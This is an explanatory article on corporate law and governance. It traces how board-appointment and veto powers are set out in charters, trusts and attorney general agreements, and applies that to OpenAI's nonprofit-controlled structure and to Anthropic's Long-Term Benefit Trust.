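# Who Ultimately Controls OpenAI and Anthropic: The Evidence of Charters, Trusts and Attorney General Filings

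## How control of a company is read from its documents

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, in 2021. Both now do business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' financial interests. In both, a body that is not an ordinary investor has the right to choose directors. At OpenAI this body is a nonprofit foundation, and at Anthropic it is a trust.

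When the people at the top of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic disagree and neither side gives way, the outcome usually depends on who has the votes. The votes come from documents: a certificate on file with the state, bylaws, contracts with investors, and promises to state officials. A chief executive whom the staff would leave with also has power, as does a supplier the company cannot do without, but that power appears in no filing.

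Those documents deal with the power to appoint the board and the power to veto particular decisions, which are easy to confuse. Whoever appoints the board chooses the people who will make thousands of later decisions, while a veto holder can block a single decision, such as the release of a new model, but may have no part in choosing the board. Founders often give the two powers to different bodies.

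### Stockholders, directors and the charter

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, which lawyers call the charter, with the state. The charter sets the company's name and purpose, its classes of stock and the votes that go with each class. The "OpenAI Charter" of 2018 is a statement of principles, not a charter in this sense.

From then on, under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors runs the company or oversees the people who do. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law, because it gives the power to manage the company to the directors and not to the stockholders. Someone who owns 90 percent of the stock cannot order an engineer to delay a product, but she can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, who can give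 the order. Anthropic described the same chain when it announced its trust in 2023, and observed that the ordinary ways of holding directors to account (election, removal, lawsuits and pay in shares) all push them toward the stockholders' financial interests.

By default, stockholders elect directors every year, each share has one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. If the company doesn't hold an election, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to order one under section 211 of the Delaware Code. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director between elections with or without cause, though they normally need cause if the board is staggered, meaning that its directors' terms end in different years.

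Founders can change most of this in the charter. Section 151 of the Delaware Code allows classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power. Facebook, Google and other technology firms gave their founders shares with ten votes each, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* notes, while the public bought shares with one vote or none. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others, or reserve board seats for one class of stock, in which case only that class can remove its directors without cause. For any specified act, the charter can require a larger vote than the legal minimum, including a vote of one particular class, which in effect gives that class a veto.

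To amend the charter, the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Section 242 of the Delaware Code adds two protections. If an amendment would harm the special rights of one class, that class votes separately and can defeat it, even if its shares carry no vote on anything else. And if the charter requires a supermajority (a vote larger than a simple majority) for some act, removing that requirement takes at least the same supermajority. Bylaws may not contradict the charter. Stockholders can always amend the bylaws, and directors can too if the charter allows it.

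### Five questions and an invented company

With these rules in hand, a reader can put the same questions to any structure, however odd:

- Who elects the directors?
- Who can remove them, and on what grounds?
- Who can amend the rules that answer those two questions?
- Who must consent to major acts such as a sale, a merger or a large issue of stock?
- Who can stop one particular decision, such as the launch of a product?

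Larkspur, an invented company, has seven board seats and a charter that creates two classes of stock. Class A carries nearly all the economic value but elects only three directors, while Class B elects the other four.

| Holder | Money paid in | Shares | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large fund | $600 million | 60% of Class A | 3 of 7 |
| Other investors | $400 million | 40% of Class A | 0 of 7 |
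| A trust | $100 | All of Class B | 4 of 7 |

The fund has put in most of the money but elects only three of the seven directors. The trust, which paid a nominal sum for its Class B shares, elects the other four. The fund wins every Class A seat because it can cast its 60 percent of the Class A vote for each of its three candidates. If the charter had provided for cumulative voting, which lets a holder put all its votes behind one candidate, the smaller investors could have won one of those seats. The fund cannot remove the trust's directors without cause, because only Class B can.

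The fund could not amend the charter to abolish the Class B seats without the trust's consent. The board would have to propose the change, and the trust's directors can vote it down four to three. If two of them defected, the fund could carry the Class A vote on its own. But because the amendment would harm Class B's special rights, Class B would vote separately, and the trust could reject it.

A single clause can undo that protection. Section 102 of the Delaware Code lets drafters make most charter terms depend on outside events, including a decision by any person or body, if the charter clearly states how the event affects those terms. Larkspur's lawyers could therefore write that the Class B seats end when holders of 85 percent of Class A vote to end them. The fund would then need the votes of other investors holding another 25 percent of Class A. The trust would keep its majority only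 while holders of more than 15 percent of Class A declined to vote for ending the seats, and a count of board seats would not reveal that condition.

A veto also gives its holder some control. If Larkspur cannot sell itself without a majority vote of Class A, the fund can block any sale, but it cannot force one if the board opposes it. The trust and the fund each control something, so it is a mistake to call either one "the" controller without naming the decision.

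Suppose Larkspur's managers propose launching a risky product. The directors vote on the launch and the trust does not, but the trust has influence because it picked four of the directors and can replace them. The board could set up a safety committee of three directors with power to halt launches, since Delaware lets committees exercise most of a board's powers. If the board created the committee by resolution, it could abolish it by an ordinary vote the night before the launch, whereas abolishing a committee whose power is in the charter would require a charter amendment. The charter can also change how much each director's vote counts. The trust's four directors outnumber the fund's three, but they would lose six to four if the charter gave each of the fund's directors two votes.

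A contract can also shift control without changing anyone's shareholding, so share ownership alone may not show who controls a company. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on a Delaware case, describes MPower Financing, which lends to international students and ran short of cash in late 2024. Two funds that already owned about a quarter of its common stock agreed to lend it $28.125 million through a note convertible into stock. Full conversion of what MPower owed them would have raised their stake to about 85 percent. A governance agreement also let them name seven directors, a majority of the board, and block new stock, new debt, mergers, charter changes, changes in the size of the board, the hiring and firing of managers, and a bankruptcy filing.

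### Companies, charities and trusts that serve a purpose

MPower was a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that OpenAI and Anthropic both use. Delaware has offered it since 2013. The founders of a PBC name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Section 365 of the Delaware Code then requires the directors to balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute does not rank the three and provides no formula for balancing them.

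Under the doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case, directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong man to run a public forum. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held, in the MPower case, that the *Revlon* duty does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. It was the first Delaware decision on what such directors owe in a sale of control. MPower's stockholders lost their claim that a committee of directors had searched too little for a better price. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision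 Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the stockholders complained only about money and did not challenge the rest of the committee's balancing of interests.

The court relied on a safe harbor in the statute, under which directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that no person of sound judgment would approve. This standard is low enough that a board can meet it when it delays a product out of caution and, in most circumstances, when it ships the product for the revenue. PBC status therefore gives directors more discretion but does little to determine how they use it, which is the reason Anthropic gave for adding a trust. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its charter or bylaws go further, so the reporting rule is little help to outsiders. A company can also give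 up PBC status. Cooley notes that Delaware has not required a supermajority for this since 2020, so a company that wants a higher barrier has to write one into its charter.

A charitable nonprofit has no stockholders. Delaware's nonprofits are "nonstock" corporations, and the law treats whoever has the right to elect the governing board as their members. Many charities give that right to the sitting directors, who choose their own colleagues and successors. Lawyers call such a board self-perpetuating. For this kind of board, the answer to the five questions is repeatedly the directors. They elect the directors and, because nobody else is entitled to vote, also remove them. By default, a majority of the board can amend the charter alone, because section 242 requires members' approval only where the charter does.

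An organization in which only the board elects directors is vulnerable if the board itself fails. *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026), a Delaware case, concerned a small charity with no stock, no members and one director, who died in May 2022. His death left no one with authority to appoint a successor. His widow later gave away about $80,000 of the foundation's money, held a meeting that purported to elect her, and then asked the court to backdate her election to cover the gifts. Wright, the magistrate, recommended refusing but noted that a court could still appoint her from a later date.

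Charities can own companies. Delaware law doesn't let a nonprofit corporation merge with a public benefit corporation (PBC), but the nonprofit can hold and vote stock in one. The nonprofit's board, which appoints its own members, is then at the top of the chain of control, so a reader has to ask the five questions about both the company and the charity.

A purpose trust is another way to put someone other than investors in that position. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. In a purpose trust, the trustees hold it for a purpose instead, such as looking after a building or seeing that a company keeps to its mission. Trustees who hold stock can vote it like any other stockholder. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes purpose trusts as a tool for "steward-ownership" of ordinary businesses, in which the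 people who make the decisions do not gain directly from higher profits.

Delaware allows a trust for any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain. Such a trust may have no beneficiary to complain if the trustees break its terms, so its founders can appoint an "enforcer" to hold them to those terms, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if the founders do not. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and applies to both existing and new trusts, gives enforcers fiduciary duties when they act in that role. It also requires that, where a trust has no beneficiary, every serving enforcer state in writing that they agree or do not object before anyone uses the statute's out-of-court route to modify the trust. The trust agreement can change both rules. It also specifies who appoints the trustees and who can amend their powers, but it can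 be hard to obtain because, unlike a corporate charter, it does not have to be filed with the state.

### Why the state watches charities

Stockholders can in principle protect themselves, because they have money at stake, know who they are, and can vote directors out or sue them. A charity's beneficiaries are usually an open-ended group, such as the sick of a city or students not yet born. In an old Delaware opinion that Counsel Stack reproduces, the chancellor explained that suits on behalf of such a group are left to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, because no member of an indefinite public can show a greater interest in the charity than anyone else. The legal scholar Brody traces the attorney general's role to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country, and finds that the role exists in some form in essentially every state.

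OpenAI's class of beneficiaries is completely open-ended. In Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state describes its attorney general as the representative of "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has a role, with primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets under the California Code's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2024). The same sentence of the act covers "public benefit corporations", which in California law are a kind of nonprofit, whereas a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Neither attorney general supervises a Delaware PBC merely because its charter names a public benefit.

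A state official who oversees a charity can also oversee, through the charity, a company it controls. If a noncharitable purpose trust controls the company instead, no state official has this role by default, and only those designated by the trust agreement or a court can enforce the trust.

### What each kind of document can prove

Filed charters are the best evidence of who has which votes because they create those votes. The officer who signs one affirms under penalties of perjury that the facts in it are true. Delaware keeps a permanent public copy, and courts accept a certified copy as evidence that the company took the steps needed to bring the charter into effect, unless someone proves otherwise. But a charter sets out the rights of each class of stock without listing who owns the shares. If it gives four seats to Class B, a reader needs another document to find out who holds Class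 B. Its terms may also depend on an outside event, as in Larkspur's 85 percent clause. Legally, the charter is the original plus every amendment on file, so a copy from three years ago proves only what the rules were then.

A securities prospectus, the document a company publishes when it sells stock to the public, often fills those gaps. It names large holders and summarizes important contracts, and the registration statement it belongs to includes many of the underlying texts as exhibits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company and its directors can face liability for material falsehoods in that statement, so their lawyers check it closely. The prospectus is therefore a careful description of the company on a given date, but a sentence in it doesn't necessarily bind the company. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, according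 to ABC News.

Signed agreements with a state come next. They can contain promises that aren't in a charter, and the other party is an official with legal powers. The California Department of Justice's (2025) agreement with OpenAI first sets out the attorney general's authority over charities, then the company's promises. Such an agreement proves what the parties promised, but not that they kept their promises or that the company has changed its charter to match.

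A state's press summary is a poor substitute for the signed text, because control depends on exact wording. The Delaware Department of Justice reports that OpenAI's nonprofit will have the "sole" power to appoint the for-profit company's directors, "as well as the power to remove" them. This leaves open whether someone else can remove them too. According to the summary, the attorney general will also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance, which gives the official time to object but no right to refuse the changes.

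Company announcements are weaker evidence, but they are useful because they show what a company wanted the public to understand, and later filings can confirm or contradict them. Their usual fault is omission. Anthropic candidly disclosed in its 2023 announcement that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not give the threshold, so readers could not judge how safe the trust was. Such a clause would make the trustees' power fragile if the threshold were 55 percent but would hardly matter if it were 95 percent.

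Descriptions of unpublished contracts come last. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain how the trustees obtain information from the company, when the company may withhold it, and which stockholders may enforce the trust. They served as Anthropic's outside counsel in designing and drafting the arrangement, so they were in a position to know its terms but were not neutral. An outsider could not check their account against the agreements themselves. They also leave out figures, saying only that stockholders may enforce the trust if they have held a "sufficient percentage" of the equity for a "sufficient period".

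The ranking covers how far a document can be trusted, which is separate from how important it is. MPower's governance agreement decided who ran the company, yet it was a private contract of the kind that outsiders often know only by description. When a charter or prospectus refers to an unpublished agreement, it is sensible to conclude that part of the answer is missing, however reliable the published documents seem.

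Even a complete set of documents would leave room for dispute about whether anyone uses the powers they grant. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory, because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen had already called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

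The charge is serious, but documents alone cannot settle it. An unused power may be ineffective, or it may work without being used, because directors who know who can dismiss them have reason to avoid being dismissed. Outsiders would need a record of conflict to tell which is true, such as a director voted out, a release held back over the managers' objections, or minutes showing that a proposal was withdrawn because the controlling body was going to refuse it. Weissman is right that the burden of proof falls on those who claim the control is real, but his evidence is only that the power has gone unused. That evidence is stronger the longer a body has had both the power and an occasion to use it.

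## OpenAI's nonprofit board over a capped-profit company, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI started as a charity whose directors chose one another. Jonathan Levy, its incorporator, filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. In August 2017, its lawyers sent copies of the certificate and bylaws to California's attorney general as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

### A charity that nobody could buy into

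The certificate stated that OpenAI, Inc.'s purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology. The company would seek to open-source that technology "when applicable" and would not exist for anyone's private gain. The certificate did not mention safety or artificial general intelligence. It irrevocably dedicated all the company's property to the charitable purpose, so if OpenAI closed, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to a government.

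Two one-line articles matter more for control. Under them, OpenAI would have no members and no capital stock, so nobody could buy a vote. The January 2016 bylaws seem to contradict the certificate on members, since they make directors the members while they serve, but either way the directors held the votes. As members, they had the exclusive right to elect directors, remove them with or without cause, set the size of the board between one and seven, and amend the bylaws. They also voted on any change to the certificate.

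The 2017 form lists Chris Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as directors. Any two of them could have removed the third by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice, but a routine board resolution passed without a meeting needed every director's signature. A majority of the board could also dismiss the chief executive, subject to any employment contract.

Donating to OpenAI did not give donors a vote. Musk gave about $38 million, according to the undisputed facts in a federal court's 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. His vote came from his board seat, and he lost that vote when he resigned in February 2018, although he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. By then, the case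 had made public many private documents from these years.

### The mission and who could rewrite it

American charities describe their mission each year on a tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said it aimed to advance digital intelligence in whatever way would probably do humanity the most good, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly.

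OpenAI dropped the passage about sharing plans from its mission statement in 2018. In 2021 it changed its goal from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. In 2022 it added "safely", making the mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity", and OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 kept that wording. The 2024 return, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the company's restructuring.

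The word "safely" had been in two earlier filings, although Fortune (2026) reported that it had been in all of them. The phrase "safe AI technology" goes back to 2016. Removing "safely" also changed less than it seemed to. Willison points out that the tax authority can use the statement in the filing to judge whether a charity deserves its exemption, but the binding purpose is in the certificate, which OpenAI had amended in April 2020. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a 2025 appeal to the attorneys general against OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, quotes the amended purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The 2024 tax return repeated almost word for word this phrase, which had been in the certificate for years.

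OpenAI's stated intentions constrained it even less. When it applied for its tax exemption in 2016, it told the authorities that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit entities or play any role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Within three years it had a for-profit subsidiary and a commercial deal with Microsoft.

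In the OpenAI Charter of 2018, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger for the promise. It names nobody to decide whether the trigger has been met, so under the bylaws the decision fell to the board.

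### A company underneath the charity

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take more capital than donations could supply, and they considered several for-profit structures. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, testified at trial that Musk did not object to a for-profit structure but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The founders could not agree, and Musk left.

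In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary called OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners put in money or work and share the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

Investors in OpenAI LP received an interest in the partnership, which the nonprofit controlled through its board. Only the directors could vote for directors, so investing in the partnership, regardless of the amount, did not give anyone a vote on who sat on the board.

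Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, even after investing $13 billion. It bought a limited partnership interest in July 2019 and put more money into the partnership in 2021. Its largest investment, in January 2023, went into OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced the partnership as the vehicle for investors. Karen Brenner of NYU's Stern School of Business told Fortune (2023) that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally".

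OpenAI's investment paperwork began with a warning in a large purple box, and everyone who signed agreed that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The operating agreement of OpenAI Global advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". A similar notice is on the cover of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a company that held stakes in the business, including employees' stakes. The company might never make a profit, and it could put all its cash into research without owing its members anything.

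These warnings gave the Charter some contractual weight. An investor who complained that the board had delayed a profitable product for safety would already have signed a page accepting that it might. The warnings mostly protected the board by making caution easier to defend, and did little for an outsider who thought the board was not cautious enough.

### Directors without a stake

Directors whom investors cannot elect may still care about profit if they own part of the business. OpenAI therefore announced that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. It also said that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees.

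In March 2019 the board had eight members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley did not. At most three of the eight could hold financial stakes, so at least five could vote on a payout.

The rule was about ownership, so an executive with a salary but no stake in the partnership counted as disinterested. Hoffman's case was less clear because his charitable foundation was an investor. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether a foundation's stake counted as its founder's, or who determined whether a decision involved a conflict.

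The list names eight directors, but the 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven. The directors had the power to raise that limit and had probably done so, which would mean the copy of the bylaws filed in California in 2017 was already out of date.

### The profit cap

The cap limited how much money an investor could take out. OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment for the first round, so a fund that put $10 million into the partnership in that round could receive up to $1 billion. If the fund's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, it would keep $1 billion and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

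OpenAI negotiated caps investor by investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. Microsoft's terms, which the court set out in *Musk v. Altman*, were well below 100 times:

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

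That comes to $92 billion on $13 billion, before the annual increases. If the increases compounded, the largest cap would double in about four years. OpenAI's own witness put the cap for the whole partnership at more than $250 billion, which investors had to receive before the nonprofit shared in what was left.

In a 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that the profit cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". The cap was indeed a loose limit on how much investors could make, and it did not affect who chose the board.

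### What the papers showed in mid-2023, and what they left out

A reader of the public documents in mid-2023 could reasonably conclude that the nonprofit's board had final authority over every safety decision at OpenAI. The board could order the company to hold back a model and dismiss a chief executive who refused. Investors could not replace the directors, and the only outside bodies with authority over the board were public ones, such as the courts, the tax authority and the attorneys general.

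OpenAI had said that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* explains that this decision would effectively have ended the partnership. OpenAI's *Our structure* still maintains that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. The documents support this claim as far as the choice of directors goes.

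The 2016 bylaws let directors inspect the books but did not require managers to bring a product launch to them, so the board might not hear of a decision in time to stop it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two directors, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, learned of it from screenshots on social media, according to depositions that GeekWire read. Sam Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed them about this release. OpenAI later gave a Safety and Security Committee explicit power to halt a release.

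Microsoft also had a veto that the partnership announcement did not mention. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 describes "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. These included changes to the company's structure, mergers, and the same payouts that only disinterested directors could vote on. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the money, so none of these decisions could pass without its approval. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his case, but a Microsoft executive confirmed in a deposition that the approval rights covered a later restructuring. He also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board. Microsoft could not appoint a director or stop a model release.

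A bigger omission was the board's dependence on people and machines it did not control. The court found that, after creating the partnership, OpenAI moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all its employees into the for-profit. The charity kept its authority over the business but had few resources to continue the work if the business collapsed.

The business in turn ran on Microsoft's computers. Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft would build OpenAI a supercomputer and be the exclusive cloud provider to both the nonprofit and the company. Microsoft also obtained a license, broadened with each investment, to commercialize OpenAI's technology, and the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI. None of this gave Microsoft a vote on safety, but directors who defied it would have been opposing the company that supplied OpenAI's computing and could already sell products built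 on OpenAI's technology.

Employees were even harder to bind. Under the Aestas agreement, a quarter of a member's stake vested by default after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Members who left forfeited the unvested part, and they also lost the vested part unless they signed a release of legal claims within 60 days. These terms gave employees a strong financial reason to stay, but a weaker one if another employer offered to make up the loss.

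In November 2023 the board voted 4-0 to remove Altman as chief executive, without consulting Microsoft. Hundreds of employees then said they would leave for Microsoft, which estimated that hiring them would cost roughly $25 billion. The board reinstated Altman five days after the vote.

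## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed, 2021 to 2023

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had written most of the OpenAI Charter, according to a May 2024 article in TIME. In 2021 they set up Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary stockholders and no controlling charity, and began planning a separate body that would eventually choose most of the company's directors.

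### The purpose clause and the first committee

Anthropic changed the purpose clause in its Delaware certificates after 2021 (Willison, 2026). The 2021 clause stated the benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaced this phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic still gave this as its purpose in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing.

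The newer wording gives directors a slightly better basis for giving up a present gain because of a distant risk. The change probably has little legal effect, since the original already included the word "responsibly" and neither version mentions safety. In any case, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

The idea for the Trust dates to 2021, two years before TIME says the founders decided to create it. In a footnote to its September 2023 announcement, Anthropic explained that it had written a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the investment documents for that year's Series A, its first big sale of stock to outsiders. Those investors therefore bought stock under terms that already provided for a body with the power to elect directors, though the committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023. In the interval,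 Anthropic looked for members and had lawyers search the design for weaknesses. The lawyers included John Morley of Yale, David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the firm Wilson Sonsini, and Noah Feldman of Harvard.

Anthropic did not explain in the announcement why the committee became a trust. One likely reason is that a trust can own stock. If a committee exists only in investment contracts, the parties can reduce its rights by renegotiating them. The rights of a special class of stock are set out in the certificate of incorporation, where the separate class vote protects them.

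### Class T stock

Anthropic amended its certificate at the close of its Series C, a $450 million funding round in May 2023 whose investors included Google and Salesforce. The amendment created Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which lets it elect and remove a set number of directors. The Trust at first had 1,000 of these shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The number of shares didn't affect the Trust's power, because no other class of stock votes for the Class T seats. Morley and colleagues described the shares' financial claim as very small.

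Anthropic also created a board seat for Series C and later investors, so that they would still have a director of their own after the Trust had its majority.

Class T also came with "protective provisions", a phrase venture investors generally use for vetoes, such as a right to refuse a sale of the company. As Anthropic described them, the Trust's provisions entitled it only to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies at AI Lab Watch, ordered the certificate from the state in 2024. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reports, for example, that from July 2024 Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes.

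Five days' notice was enough time to telephone the directors, but the trustees could act only through the directors they had elected. With one director out of five, they could object and perhaps persuade the board, and with three they could expect it to listen, though the directors would still make the decision.

### The trustees

The Trust is a common-law trust under Delaware law with five voting trustees. A Delaware trust company serves as an additional, administrative trustee. Its role is narrow, mainly to ensure that Delaware's law and courts govern the arrangement.

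The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust with the same purpose as Anthropic. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. This task is broader than guarding safety, and a trustee who wanted Anthropic to disregard its investors entirely would be working against the Trust's purpose.

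One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post wondered why the founders had not chosen a charitable trust. It was probably because a purpose that includes stockholders' returns is hard to present as charitable. Because the Trust is not charitable, it has no attorney general overseeing it by default, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers discussed this drawback in 2023.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a search that took a year:

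- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US

The trustees received modest pay and no stock in Anthropic, which removed the most obvious reason to favor a profitable launch over a cautious one. But some of them came from the same circle as the people they were meant to oversee. Effective Ventures supports projects in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement to which many of Anthropic's staff and early investors also had links.

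Each trustee serves for one year, and the trustees elect their own successors. Morley and colleagues compare this arrangement to a hospital board. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but Israel said in 2023 that executives could not veto the choice. The lawyers' reason for the short terms was that trustees would face frequent review by their peers. Under the same rule, a trustee who quarrels with the other four can lose the seat within a year, and no one has to give a reason.

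Because the trustees choose their own successors, they can also leave seats empty. Matheny left in December 2023, three months after the announcement, and Christiano left in April 2024. Stein-Perlman complained later in 2024 that the trustees had replaced neither of them.

Trustees who meet occasionally and have other jobs will know little about a company unless it tells them. A separate agreement lets Anthropic's trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information, or where the cost is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the Trust. These exceptions seem narrow, but Anthropic makes the first decision about whether one applies, and Morley and colleagues do not explain who settles a dispute.

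### From one seat to three

In the autumn of 2023 Anthropic's board had five seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held one. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, held another and represented the common stockholders. Luke Muehlhauser represented the Series A investors, and Yasmin Razavi represented the Series C investors. The fifth seat was for the Trust's first director. As the company reached certain milestones, the Trust would also gain the right to fill the seats held by Daniela Amodei and Muehlhauser.

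| Stage | Seats the Trust elects | Seats others elect | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 5 | 4 | Planned for autumn 2023 |
| Second | 2 of 5 | 3 | A milestone that put the date in July 2024 |
| Final | 3 of 5 | 2 | 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first |

In its announcement, Anthropic promised only that the Trust would elect a majority "within 4 years". The certificate contained the exact rule for the final stage, which a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post later quoted. Anthropic raised the money much sooner than the schedule required. TIME, which had seen Anthropic's incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that the final stage would take effect that November. The board's finding would have come eight months earlier, in about March 2024, when Amazon invested another $2.75 billion.

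Anthropic said it moved in steps because it wanted time to correct an untested structure and suspected that a young company works best with simple governance and few people to satisfy. As a company grows, it affects more people who have no contract with it, so checks become more important. A funding trigger fits that reasoning because the amount an AI company has raised roughly indicates how large a model it can build. The trigger also prevented Anthropic from raising unlimited sums for four years before handing over the board majority.

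The eight months, however, ran from the date on which the board *determined* that the total had reached $6 billion, and until then the Trust elected only a minority of that board. A reluctant board could have delayed the determination, but there is no sign that this one did.

The Trust was due to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024, when the trustees chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's Trust had the right to fill one board seat but had not announced a director.

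### Why the founders chose a trust

The reasons Anthropic and Morley and colleagues gave for a trust are also relevant to having a nonprofit parent or leaving control with the founders, though neither source explicitly argued against those options.

Anthropic based its case for the Trust on externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who are not party to it. Customers and employees can refuse bad terms, but a family living downwind of a factory cannot refuse its pollution. Anthropic argued that the larger these effects are, the worse a company serves the public if its directors answer only to stockholders. It thought that AI's externalities might be larger than any before, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and that law and custom had not yet adapted. PBC status alone gave no representative of the public the power to replace directors who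 ignored the public's interests, so Anthropic designed the Trust to be "a different kind of stockholder".

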